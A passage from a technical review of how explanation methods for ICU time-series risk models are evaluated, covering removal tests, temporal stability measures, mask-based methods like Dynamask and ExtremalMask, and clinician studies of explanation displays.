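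The ranking of methods is now mostly of historical interest because it predates WinIT, Dynamask and DeltaSHAP. The rescaling remains more relevant. In the 2026 autoencoder study by Yeo and colleagues, rescaled gradients scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on all five networks in the main removal test.

Ismail and colleagues recognised that planted signals also have a weakness. The block contains many readings that all indicate the class, and a network may need only some of them. An explanation that marks only the readings the network used would be faithful but still lose points for omitting the others. Leung and colleagues' spike simulation largely avoids this problem because a single reading decides the outcome.

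*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) combines the two approaches, using a new removal test and a new artificial dataset with known signals and adjustable difficulty. The removal test was meant to avoid three weaknesses of earlier evaluations: reliance on human judgement, retraining, and altered records that no longer resemble the training data.

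Even a sound test can mislead if it reports only an average. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore measures the average fall in the model's score as a program corrupts more of the top-ranked readings, then examines how those falls are distributed. Two methods could both show an average fall of 20 points, one with a fall of about 20 in every case and the other with a fall of 40 in half the cases and none in the rest. A nurse reading one patient's explanation would much prefer the first method.

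### Three ways to hide a pressure reading

For hospital data, the practical question is how many neighbours to remove along with an important reading. Leung and colleagues, who developed WinIT, compared three rules, which they call masking strategies. Take a patient with these invented hourly pressures, and suppose an explanation ranks the midnight reading first:

| Time | 23:00 | 00:00 | 01:00 | 02:00 | 03:00 | 04:00 |
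|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (mmHg) | 72 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 70 | 71 |

The END rule, which Tonekaboni and colleagues used for FIT, replaces every pressure from midnight to the end of the record with the last value before midnight, 72. The STD rule stops hiding readings once the pressure has moved more than one standard deviation from the first hidden value. If the standard deviation is 10 mmHg, it hides the readings from 00:00 to 02:00 and stops at 03:00, because the 03:00 reading of 70 is 12 mmHg above the first hidden value, 58. STD-BAL hides readings in the same way but works down the ranking until it has hidden a fixed total number.

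END favours explanations that point to early readings. In a 48-hour record, marking a pressure in hour 5 hides 44 readings, while marking one in hour 46 hides three. This bias lowers the scores of gradient methods most, because they tend to highlight recent steps in recurrent networks. Leung and colleagues suspect this is because the gradient fades as it passes back through time. STD reduces the bias, and STD-BAL hides about the same amount of data for each explanation. But STD-BAL may score an explanation too low if it points to information spread over many hours, because hiding a fixed amount of data removes less of that information.

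The choice of rule changed how the explanation methods ranked on MIMIC-III. The task was to predict death from 28 variables recorded over 48 hours, and the test hid each patient's 50 top-ranked readings plus any others the rule required. Under END, the model's AUROC fell by 0.099 with WinIT's ranking, 0.082 with Dynamask's, 0.073 with FIT's and only 0.020 with that of Integrated Gradients. Under the two STD rules, the gradient methods ranked differently relative to FIT and the simpler removal methods. WinIT came first under all three rules, though the AUROC drop with its ranking shrank to 0.076 under STD.

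That consistency is the best evidence for WinIT, but all three rules resemble the way WinIT computes its scores. They hide one variable from a given reading onward, as WinIT does, and differ from it only in the replacement value. An independent test would need to remove information in some other way.

### Rankings that contradict each other

Other papers have run such tests, and WinIT often does badly in them. The table compares it with Dynamask and Integrated Gradients. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each row uses a different measure or replacement.

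| Study and replacement | Integrated Gradients | WinIT | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues: last earlier value, to the end of the record | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.082 |
| Kim and colleagues: last known value, newest readings only | 13.46 | 10.06 | not tested |
| Yeo and colleagues: nearest measured value (five networks) | 0.031–0.067 | 0.020–0.032 | 0.012–0.034 |
| Yeo and colleagues: deletion (five networks) | 0.061–0.112 | 0.027–0.064 | 0.043–0.252 |

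In the DeltaSHAP paper, Kim and colleagues found that WinIT did worse than Integrated Gradients on sepsis as well as on the MIMIC-III task in the table. That test leaves out older causes, which WinIT is built to find. When the same group tested the whole window in the SWING experiment, WinIT again did better than Integrated Gradients.

The autoencoder study's results are harder to dismiss because it allowed readings from the whole 48 hours. With nearest values as replacements, WinIT scored below Integrated Gradients on all five networks. So did Dynamask, the method that made no errors in the July preprint. Dynamask beat a random ranking, which scored between 0.002 and 0.007, but not by much in absolute terms.

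Yeo and colleagues chose the nearest measured value of the same variable as the replacement because it keeps the record realistic. But for an autocorrelated signal, the nearest value is often almost the same as the one it replaces, so the test may remove very little. They repeated the comparison with two other rules. One deletes the measurement, which also removes the information that it was taken. The other replaces it with the variable's median over the training patients. The table shows the best method for each network under each rule.

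| Network | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | autoencoder (0.086) | autoencoder (0.197) | Integrated Gradients (0.100) |
| The same with prior training | autoencoder (0.076) | autoencoder (0.071) | Integrated Gradients (0.086) |
| HyMaTE | autoencoder (0.097) | attention (0.143) | autoencoder (0.099) |
| BAT | autoencoder (0.043) | rescaled gradients (0.100) | rescaled gradients (0.071) |
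| STraTS | rescaled gradients (0.071) | Dynamask (0.252) | Integrated Gradients (0.106) |

The autoencoder, the researchers' own method, performs best on four of the five networks under their main rule. It performs best on two under deletion and on one under the median, where its lead is only 0.001. On STraTS, Dynamask scores about half as high as Integrated Gradients under the nearest-value rule but more than twice as high under deletion. This change may be partly because Yeo and colleagues fitted Dynamask's masks with the same kind of replacement that the test then used.

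The methods in this study also differ from the published ones. The usual generators for FIT and WinIT take a dense, regular grid as input, while these networks take sparse, irregular records. Yeo and colleagues tried several adaptations and reported the one that scored best, which deletes measurements and has no generator. So the study shows that WinIT's subtraction performs poorly without realistic replacements, but it provides little evidence about the original method on the hourly grids Leung and colleagues built it for.

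Dynamask needed adapting too, because it had to blend the networks' internal codes for each measurement. Three related methods scored near random after similar changes, and Yeo and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because they doubted the adapted versions worked properly. The same doubt applies to Dynamask's low scores, which are also hard to reconcile. Its average for STraTS over three tasks and two databases is 0.034, but the detailed results list 0.204 for one of those six combinations and 0.033 for another, so the other four would have to be negative on average.

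Clinicians could not settle the dispute by looking at the explanations. Yeo and colleagues measured how plausible the explanations would look to a doctor by checking whether the top-ranked readings counted as signs of severe illness under the SOFA score. WinIT did better on this measure than Integrated Gradients on four of the five networks and was the best of all methods on two. Yet replacing WinIT's top-ranked readings changed the predictions less than replacing those of Integrated Gradients.

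### What would settle the matter

The easiest step would be to run the original WinIT, with its generator, and the original Dynamask on the recurrent network from Leung and colleagues' study, then score both with the replacement rules from Yeo and colleagues. If WinIT still scored higher, the later result would probably come from the different networks or the adaptations. If WinIT lost its lead, the change of test would explain the later result.

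A lasting answer needs a shared benchmark with planted signals, preferably in real ICU records, which already contain autocorrelation, forward-filled laboratory values and tests that doctors ordered because they were worried. The benchmark could add outcomes that depend on a known rule, such as a fall in pressure two hours earlier, and include pairs of models in which one responds to the level and the other to the trend. At least some of the models should have a known formula. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* recommends using linear models with known coefficients and counting the links that an explanation adds or misses. With a trained network, only the rule behind the data is known, so if an explanation disagrees with that rule, either the explanation is wrong or the network learned something else.

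The benchmark would also have to fix the replacement values in advance and use the same ones for every method, preferably under several replacement rules. Each rule could be judged by measuring how well a classifier distinguishes altered records from real ones and how accurately the removed value can be reconstructed from what remains. Both should be difficult. Zeros make altered records easy to detect, and nearest values often make the removed value easy to reconstruct. A generator that draws varied but plausible courses for a whole stretch of signal could do reasonably well on both measures.

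Some readings have no replacement that is realistic and also removes the reading's information. If the rest of the record determines a value exactly, as it does for a forward-filled copy, any other value is unrealistic, and the same value removes nothing. A test that uses only realistic records therefore cannot divide credit among the copies of a blood result. It can only remove the result from every cell where it appears.

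## Should an explanation stay stable from one prediction to the next?

A model that updates every five minutes makes 288 predictions a day for each patient, and each can have its own explanation. If the explanation highlights blood pressure at 02:10, sodium at 02:15 and temperature at 02:20 while the patient has hardly changed, staff will probably stop reading it. Stability is easier to check than faithfulness, because comparing two explanations doesn't require knowing the correct one, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

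### Reruns, noise and neighbouring times

LIME and sampled Shapley values give different explanations when rerun on the same input because they draw altered inputs at random. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) compared explanations from repeated runs and found that LIME's stability depended heavily on the type of prediction model, while SHAP was more consistent. Drawing more samples reduces the variation but takes longer, and fixing the random seed only hides it.

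Monitors are noisy, so a method should also give similar explanations for a pressure of 64 and a pressure of 65. Even Shapley values can fail to do this. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP explanations of a heart-disease model for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The scores for age were positive for some patients and negative for others, even when their ages were almost the same.

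Cut-offs make the problem worse, whether they are the edges of LIME's bins or the limit in a rule such as "glucose is high". *INTERVenE* (2026), a model that turns patient records into labelled states, shows how often values lie near them. Of 9.43 million observations from the first 48 hours of 57,078 admissions, 8.34 percent were close to a cut-off and 3.98 percent were exactly on one. For glucose, "close" meant between 178 and 182 mg/dl, with the cut-off at 180. To save computing time, *DynSurvX* screens variables before it works out when each one mattered. This screen is also a cut-off, so a variable near the limit could drop in and out of successive explanations.

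*Temporal stability* is how little an explanation changes between neighbouring predictions when the patient has hardly changed. The definition has to mention the patient's state because an explanation should change when blood pressure collapses. Random sampling and monitor noise both reduce temporal stability, so it helps to run the method twice at 02:10 before comparing 02:10 with 02:15. If the two runs differ as much as the two times do, the difference between the times is not evidence that the patient changed.

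### A simple measure, and a recent index

One can count how many of the five highest-ranked variables stay the same. If $A_t$ is the set of the top five at time $t$, the overlap is

$$O_t=\frac{|A_t\cap A_{t+1}|}{5}.$$

Here is an invented example:

| Prediction | Five highest-ranked variables | Overlap with the previous five |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | pressure, lactate, heart rate, noradrenaline, urine output | |
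| 02:15 | pressure, noradrenaline, heart rate, lactate, temperature | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 02:20 | pressure, sodium, temperature, glucose, heart rate | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Whether an overlap of 0.6 is good depends on the number of variables. Two random lists of five share on average 2 percent of their entries when drawn from 231 variables and 63 percent when drawn from eight. The overlap also doesn't measure whether a variable raises or lowers the risk, so it can stay at 1 even if pressure raises the risk at 02:10 and lowers it at 02:15.

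Measured stability also depends on whether one counts variables or single readings. If a model uses only the current pressure, the credit moves to a new reading every five minutes, so successive explanations share no readings even though they all credit the same variable.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an index that uses all the scores. If $\bar d$ is the average distance between the score lists of successive predictions, temporal reliability is

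$$R_{\text{time}}=\frac{1}{1+\bar d}.$$

The index is 0.8 when the average distance is 0.25, and 1 when the explanations are identical. With an ordinary distance, the index depends on the units. An average change of 14 percentage points gives 0.07, but the same change written as 0.14 gives 0.88.

The measurements are puzzling. The table shows the average distance between successive explanations, so lower means more stable.

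| Explanation | Brain recordings | Movement sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| SHAP | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| Shuffling each input | 0.475 | 0.418 | 0.937 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Random scores rank as the most stable on all three datasets. Scores drawn afresh at each step should vary widely, and they did very badly when Sengupta and colleagues instead tested stability by adding noise to the input. Perhaps the random scores hardly changed along the sequence. Either way, a measure on which random scores do best cannot rank the other methods. The paper also describes SHAP as less consistent over time than Integrated Gradients on the brain recordings, although SHAP's distance there is smaller.

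### Fourteen methods on two ICU patients

To study the problem, Yadav and Subbian (June 2025) trained CrossFormer, a small transformer variant, on the Swiss HiRID intensive care data to predict circulatory failure every five minutes. They blocked the model's connections to later time steps, then applied 14 explanation methods to two patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of failure.

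Nine of the methods produce a separate map of scores for every prediction, and the other five produce one map for the whole stay. Yadav and Subbian compared the nine methods' maps at steps 199 and 200 for one patient and at steps 1,099 and 1,100 for the other. Both patients were in circulatory failure at the time, so the five minutes between steps should have made little difference.

| Methods | What the maps looked like |
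|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Sequential Integrated Gradients | sharp changes between adjacent steps; nearly all credit on the current step |
| Occlusion, augmented occlusion, ablation, permutation | sharp changes between adjacent steps; some maps resembled random noise or credited later readings |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | fairly smooth, but concentrated on one or two variables with almost constant scores |
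| FIT | abrupt changes over time |
| RETAIN, which explains itself through its attention weights | smooth, but within a narrow range and mostly high after failure had begun |
| Dynamask, ExtremalMask | smooth, with scores that rose before failure |

Yadav and Subbian object that maps that credit only the current step are almost empty and cannot show what the model relied on before the failure. They also found no agreed way to merge thousands of maps into one. For example, averaging the last hour's 12 maps would give a steadier map, but a sudden cause would have only a twelfth of its weight when it first appeared.

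### How a later reading can receive credit

Some removal methods gave credit to readings taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian treat this as a violation of causality by the methods. But if a model uses only past data, changing a reading taken at 02:30 cannot change the risk predicted at 02:10, so a removal method should give that reading a score of zero.

For occlusion, the cause could be the size of the hidden block. Hiding everything from 02:05 to 02:20 changes the 02:10 prediction because the block includes earlier readings, but the method attributes the change to the whole block. This cannot explain the same result for ablation and permutation, which Yadav and Subbian describe as altering one reading at a time. For those methods, the program may have added up changes in all the predictions of the stay, and a reading from 02:30 can legitimately affect predictions from 02:30 onward.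 Another possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If someone leaves it on, two runs on the same input differ, and the method attributes the difference to whichever reading it has just altered, which would also produce maps that look like noise.

The model itself could also be at fault. CrossFormer groups neighbouring time steps into segments. If a segment ran from 02:00 to 02:25 and the block on later readings applied only between segments, the 02:10 prediction could use readings up to 02:25, and the maps would be correct. Yadav and Subbian state that their model uses only current and earlier steps, but a leak is worth ruling out because it could explain part of the model's gain over an ordinary transformer. Their model's AUPRC was 68, compared with 35 for the transformer, which had 57 times as many parameters.

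Running the model twice, the second time with every reading after 02:10 changed and the rest left alone, would distinguish a leak from a fault in the explanation program. If there is a leak, the risk at 02:10 would differ between the two runs.

### Dynamask: penalties for error, size and jumps

Yadav and Subbian favour methods that fit a *mask*, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that marks which readings the model needs. In Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, a mask value $m_{t,i}$ near 1 keeps reading $x_{t,i}$ as it is, and a value near 0 replaces it with a blurred version. One kind of blur is a moving average:

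$$\tilde x_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W}x_{s,i}.$$

If the pressures are 71, 69 and 64 and $W=1$, the average around the middle reading is 68. With a mask value of 0.25, the model receives 68.25 instead of 69. The average includes the later reading of 64, which a live system would not yet have. A version that averages only past values did slightly worse on artificial data, with an AUROC of 0.86 for finding the important readings, compared with 0.90.

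The program starts with 0.5 everywhere and adjusts the mask, typically over 1,000 rounds, to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal L_e+\lambda_a\mathcal L_a+\lambda_c\mathcal L_c.$$

The error term compares the predictions $f$ on the original record $X$ and the altered record $\tilde X$. For a numerical output it is

$$\mathcal L_e=\sum_t\bigl(f(\tilde X)_t-f(X)_t\bigr)^2,$$

and for classes it is the cross-entropy, another measure of how far two predictions differ. The size term is

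$$\mathcal L_a=\lVert\mathrm{sort}(M)-r_a\rVert^2.$$

It sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list $r_a$ in which a chosen fraction $a$ are ones and the rest zeros. With ten readings and $a=0.2$, the target is eight zeros and two ones. The weight $\lambda_a$ grows during fitting, which pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The last term penalises jumps:

$$\mathcal L_c=\sum_{t,i}|m_{t+1,i}-m_{t,i}|.$$

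A mask of 0, 1, 1, 0 for one variable has a penalty of 2, while 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 3. Both highlight two readings, but if the errors are equal, the program selects the mask whose highlighted readings are adjacent.

### ExtremalMask: learned replacements

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects to the fixed blur. If a signal has a regular spike every hour, blurring one spike creates a record without it, and the model may react to the gap. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. His method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a second network, $g$, to produce the replacements while it fits the mask:

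$$\tilde X=M\odot X+(1-M)\odot g(X),$$

$$\lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert g(X)\rVert_1+\mathcal L\bigl(f(X),f(\tilde X)\bigr).$$

The first penalty adds up the mask values and keeps the mask small. The second pulls the replacements towards zero, which is the average after rescaling. Without it, the network could copy the patient's readings, and an empty mask would seem to explain everything. The last term is the prediction error, and no term penalizes jumps.

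On MIMIC-III, Enguehard replaced the top-ranked fifth of the readings with zeros. The predicted probability changed by 10.9 percentage points with ExtremalMask's ranking and by almost nothing with Dynamask's. But a version with zeros as replacements and no second network reached 9.6 points, so the learned replacements added little. A network that used only past values, as a live system would have to, did best at 12.2 points and varied less between repetitions.

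Neither method shows whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Enguehard acknowledges this limit and considers it important for healthcare.

### Did the masks pass the same test?

The evidence for masks comes from two patients and was judged by eye. For several methods, Yadav and Subbian printed the maps of only one patient, and they reported no overlap or other measure of stability. The benchmark also does not require predictions while a patient is in failure, so the training data may have contained no labels for steps like the four they examined. Without such labels to constrain it, a model's output can be erratic at those steps.

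A larger problem is that the experiment did not compare masks from one step to the next, the test that the gradient methods failed. Integrated Gradients produced one map for step 199 and a different one for step 200. Dynamask and ExtremalMask produced one mask for the entire stay, so there was no second mask to compare. The scores looked smooth within that single mask, which is a different property from temporal stability. A fair test would refit the mask at each step with only the data available by then, and this experiment does not show how much the mask would change.

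Fitting one mask to the whole stay also introduces hindsight. Dynamask's error term covers every prediction, so a reading taken before the failure can score highly because it affected predictions made hours later. The rise in scores before failure may therefore not have been visible at the time.

Dynamask can also enforce smoothness through a penalty weighted by $\lambda_c$. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe smoothness as a prior belief or a preference of the user, and they set $\lambda_c$ to zero in their own ICU experiment. The penalty cannot be the only source of smooth maps, since ExtremalMask has no such penalty and its map looked smooth too. Still, smoothness is weak evidence for a method that can be set to produce it, and Dynamask did poorly on some of the removal tests.

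Crediting the current step may also not be a mistake. In Enguehard's experiment, hiding the last 12 hourly values turned every prediction of death into a prediction of survival, while hiding early values had little effect. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that Dynamask itself gave more importance to late readings on MIMIC-III. Both studies used recurrent networks that predicted death, and Yadav and Subbian's transformer may use the past more. One could test this by hiding everything before the last hour. If the predicted risk hardly changes, the nearly empty maps were accurate.

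### Consistent explanations of the wrong readings

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, measured agreement between overlapping windows. They took five datasets with one signal each, including heart recordings and electricity demand, and placed each signal at the beginning, middle or end of a larger grid of random noise, which imitates a window sliding past it. A consistent method should rank the signal's readings in the same order wherever the signal sits.

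They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the range over the five datasets.

| Network | Permutation | Ablation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| Convolutional network | 0.00 to 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Transformer | 0.04 to 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.32 |

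Only the LSTM's explanations were consistent, which Balestra and colleagues attribute to credit always falling on the last time steps. On one electricity dataset, permutation was highly consistent for the LSTM, with a tau of 0.94, but when the signal was in the middle or at the end of the grid, all the top-ranked readings were noise.

In their robustness test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the signal column with a noise column. Column order means nothing, so the scores should move with the signal. For Integrated Gradients, tau was 0.70 to 0.97 with the LSTM but at most 0.25 with the convolutional network and 0.45 with the transformer. But they trained separate models on the original and swapped data, so some of the disagreement may come from the models. The shifts in the first test were also much larger than one step of a five-minute grid. The low values are a reason for caution about overlapping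 windows, but they don't show how much an ICU explanation changes in five minutes.

### When the prediction itself jumps

Sometimes the explanation changes because the model does. SHAP's scores add up to the prediction, apart from a constant. Günther and colleagues point out that if no score $\phi_j$ changes by more than $\varepsilon_j$ between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, then

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\sum_j\varepsilon_j.$$

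SHAP scores have to change when the predicted risk changes. If a model has three inputs and the risk rises by 20 points, at least one score has to change by almost 7 points. The scores can also change a lot when the risk doesn't, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Mask values do not have to add up to anything, so they can stay the same while the prediction jumps. Suppose the predicted risk goes from 20 to 45 percent and back to 22 within ten minutes, while the pressure reads 64, 63 and 64. SHAP's score for pressure might rise by 25 points and fall again. That looks alarming, but it correctly shows that the model overreacts to 1 mmHg. A smooth mask might give pressure 0.9 all three times, and a nurse would then read the 45 percent as a real deterioration caused by low pressure. Yadav and Subbian intend their explanations for people who develop and debug models, who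 have even more reason to want to see the jump.

Such jumps do occur. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* measures them by averaging, over all pairs of predictions at most ten minutes apart, the change in risk divided by the time between them:

$$L=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(t,t')\in P}\frac{|p_t-p_{t'}|}{|t-t'|}.$$

Risks of 20, 26 and 22 percent at five-minute intervals differ by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points per minute across the three pairs, an average of 0.73. For sepsis in emergency patients, the benchmark's values were 0.015 for a small GPT-2 network trained on patient records, 0.049 for XGBoost and 0.138 for a general language model without such training. For dangerously high potassium, the language model scored 10.67 and all the others scored less than 0.03. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also penalises a model that responds correctly to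 a sudden collapse. They leave the stability of explanations to future work.

Sengupta and colleagues show that stability alone is poor evidence that an explanation has found the predictive inputs. An explanation with the same scores for every input had a perfect temporal reliability of 1.0, but the inputs it ranked highest had no predictive value ($R^2$ of 0.00, where 1 is perfect). Multiplying each input by its gradient gave a reliability of only 0.21, but the top-ranked inputs predicted well ($R^2$ of 0.87).

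It is therefore more informative to look at the explanation and the risk together. For a patient whose readings have hardly changed, the combinations mean different things:

| | Explanation steady | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk steady** | what one would hope for | the method is unstable, or opposing effects in the model cancel out |
| **Risk jumps** | the explanation hides a fault in the model | the explanation may be faithful to an unstable model |

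If the risk jumps without cause, the model needs repair. One way is to penalize jumps between successive risks during training, as Hardt and colleagues do. The GPT-2 network also became steadier when it first forecast the coming measurements and then derived the risk from them. Its predicted risk of high potassium crossed the alarm threshold 0.31 times per patient instead of 1.71. But its AUROC for death in hospital fell from 0.760 to 0.711, so a steadier risk can be less accurate.

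## What can bedside staff read from a time-indexed explanation?

Nurses and doctors have only a few seconds to read an explanation, even if it is faithful and stable. Each item in a time-indexed explanation gives a variable, a time, a measured value, a direction and a strength, as in "Arterial pressure at 02:10 was 64 mmHg and raised the risk by 14 points." Ten variables recorded hourly for six hours produce 60 such items, and the reader may have several patients and other alarms to deal with. Any display therefore has to leave out some of this information or move it to a second screen.

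### What doctors and nurses asked for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The ICU doctors were asked to imagine that a model had predicted an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected themselves. The doctors wanted to know which variables had caused the alarm, so that they could compare these with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and suggested that the model could report only the very certain ones. Examples of similar patients did not appeal to them under time pressure. Many worried that prediction tools would make alarm fatigue worse.

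Later studies found that ICU clinicians strongly wanted to see trends. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as physiological trends, instead of isolated routine figures. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses in Bristol. The doctors stressed trends and wanted a patient's problems sorted by organ system, much as in the SOFA score. The nurses spoke more about the patient's history, about blood pressures that are normal for one patient and abnormal for another, and about being tired of using so many separate computer systems. With only seven participants, these differences may reflect who happened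 to raise a point.

Grouping by organ system would shorten the list, but a single score for "circulation", like other grouped scores, depends on how the program forms the group and can hide opposing effects.

The Bristol interviews also suggest that one display may need more than one time span. A doctor described returning to the ward after time away and struggling to work out a long-stay patient's current problem. That doctor needs a summary of the past several days, whereas a nurse responding to an alarm at 02:10 needs the last few minutes or hours.

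The clearest comparison of nurses and doctors comes from Germany. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four ICU nurses and four doctors mock-ups of a system that recommends ventilator settings. The two groups met separately so that the doctors would not influence the nurses. The first screen warned of unusual input values and showed the system's level of certainty, and a second gave more detail.

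| Part of the display | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Input warning and certainty | wanted them on the first screen | wanted them on the first screen |
| List of inputs the system used | chose the shortest version, without values | chose the longest version, with values and times |
| Importance of each variable | chose a bar chart of the top seven, but doubted they would use it | chose the same chart and mostly found it suitable for clinical work |
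| Heatmap of importance over time | of no interest to nursing staff | useful for research, not for daily work |
| If-then rule | not shown | rejected because it could give false security |

Most of the nurses understood the bar chart but objected that it did not help them with their work. One doctor also asked what consequences to draw from it. Both groups liked the input warning, which, unlike an attribution, can show that a recorded value may be wrong. The list with times, which the doctors chose, would also show that a lactate value is an hour and a half old.

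The difference between the groups may not be due to their professions alone, because the doctors had already helped to develop the system, while the nurses were seeing it for the first time. Still, *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) had also found that needs varied with role, and with knowledge of prediction models, when nurses and doctors in a children's ICU discussed displays of Shapley values. They preferred displays that took less effort to process.

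### Numbers, order and conflicting reasons

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of hospital staff's views, reports that staff liked risks expressed as whole-number percentages. They were confused by decimals, negative values and outputs that do not add up to 100 percent. Raw SHAP scores often have all three. A designer can round the scores and write "lowered the risk" instead of a minus sign. Converting the scores to shares of 100 percent is riskier, because a nurse who reads "blood pressure: 34%" could mistake it for the patient's risk.

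The same review found that staff wanted variables grouped and ordered by how much they contributed. Ordering by contribution works well for a single prediction, but in a display that updates every five minutes, two variables with nearly equal scores may keep swapping places. A fixed order would let a nurse find blood pressure in the same spot, and colour or bar length could show its current importance. The doctors in the German study all preferred a fixed order for the list of inputs.

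Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same alarm. Rahman showed the participants real examples of this from a system that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In one case, one method's main reason matched the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's own alarm, while none of the other method's reasons did. The participants were not very concerned, as long as the warning was correct. They would examine the patient either way, and several said a good prediction mattered more to them than a good explanation.

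That is a sensible way to treat an alarm, but it makes staff poor judges of faithfulness. One doctor preferred the method whose reasons matched what the doctor already knew about the case, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. All the predictions in the exercise were also correct. Bedside staff don't yet know whether a prediction is correct, and a convincing but wrong reason could make a false alarm look real.

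### One patient in three displays

A study published in January 2026 compared three displays and had far more participants than these interviews. The researchers first built a model that uses the past six hours of data to predict whether a patient will need a breathing tube (intubation) within the next hour. They used data from 4,608 adults in MIMIC-III, with two patients who did not need a tube for every one who did. Each record covered ten variables chosen by clinicians over seven hours, apparently including the hour to be predicted. The researchers reduced frequent measurements to hourly medians and filled gaps with the last known value or the average over all patients.

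The best of the seven types of model tested was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.94, slightly higher than that of the neural networks. According to SHAP, the most influential input was the current share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, followed by heart rate and by earlier values of the oxygen share and the breathing rate. Staff set the oxygen share themselves, so a nurse who has just raised it may receive an alert explained mainly by that increase.

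An invented patient with a predicted risk of 67 percent illustrates how the displays differ. The average prediction in this example is 33 percent, as would be typical if a third of the patients in the sample needed a tube. The table shows three variables, with their SHAP scores in brackets, measured in percentage points. All other scores are zero.

| Variable | 23:00 | 00:00 | 01:00 | 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
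| Oxygen share (%) | 40 (0) | 40 (+1) | 50 (+6) | 60 (+15) |
| Breathing rate (per min) | 20 (0) | 24 (+2) | 29 (+4) | 32 (+7) |
| Heart rate (per min) | 104 (+3) | 102 (+1) | 98 (−1) | 92 (−4) |

A simple force plot draws the scores as arrows along a scale of risk. Here the upward arrows add 39 points and the downward arrows remove 5, so the predicted risk rises from 33 to 67 percent. The reader sees the total, the direction and the strength together. But the plot usually sorts the arrows by size, so the oxygen share at 02:00 appears next to the breathing rate at 02:00, then the oxygen share at 01:00. To follow one variable over time, the reader has to search the labels for each of its hours. A separate plot for each hour would restore the order but take up more space.

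A temporal bar chart can show each score as a bar, grouped by hour. Lengths are easy to compare, so the reader can see that the oxygen share at 02:00 counted about twice as much as the breathing rate. But the bars do not show that the oxygen share itself rose from 40 to 60 percent, and ten variables over six hours would require 60 bars. Adding up the scores for each hour gives totals of 3, 4, 9 and 18 points for this patient, which show when the risk built up but not why. Adding them up for each variable gives heart rate a total of −1, which hides that it raised the risk at 23:00 and lowered it at 02:00.

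The third display, a heatmap, shows measured values and SHAP scores together. A simple version looks much like the table, with the value written in each cell and the score shown by colour, such as red for a higher risk and blue for a lower one. The reader can follow the oxygen share from 40 to 60 percent as the red deepens. But shades are harder to compare than lengths, and the total risk has to appear separately. A value the program filled in also looks like a real measurement unless the cell is marked.

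Seeing values and scores side by side can also lead staff to conclusions that the scores do not support. In the top row, the model may have responded only to the oxygen level, as in Nayebi and colleagues' heart-rate example, even though it appears to have responded to the rise.

### Which display did clinicians prefer, and which did they understand?

The researchers recruited clinicians through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and kept 206 of 217 responses after quality checks. Participants answered seven multiple-choice questions that tested their understanding. They also rated how useful and easy to use the displays were, and whether they would want to use them.

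| Display | Share who preferred it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Participants rated the heatmap highest for usefulness, ease of use and intention to use it, but they understood it least well. They answered 24 percent of the questions about it wrongly, compared with 8 percent for the force plot. Someone who asked only for their opinions would have chosen the heatmap without noticing these errors.

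The scores are comparable only if the questions were equally hard, and a display with more information allows harder questions. The overall average of 78 percent is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Even if five of the seven questions had been about the heatmap and one about each of the other displays, the average would have been 80 percent. Perhaps some questions covered something else, such as the model's overall ranking of variables.

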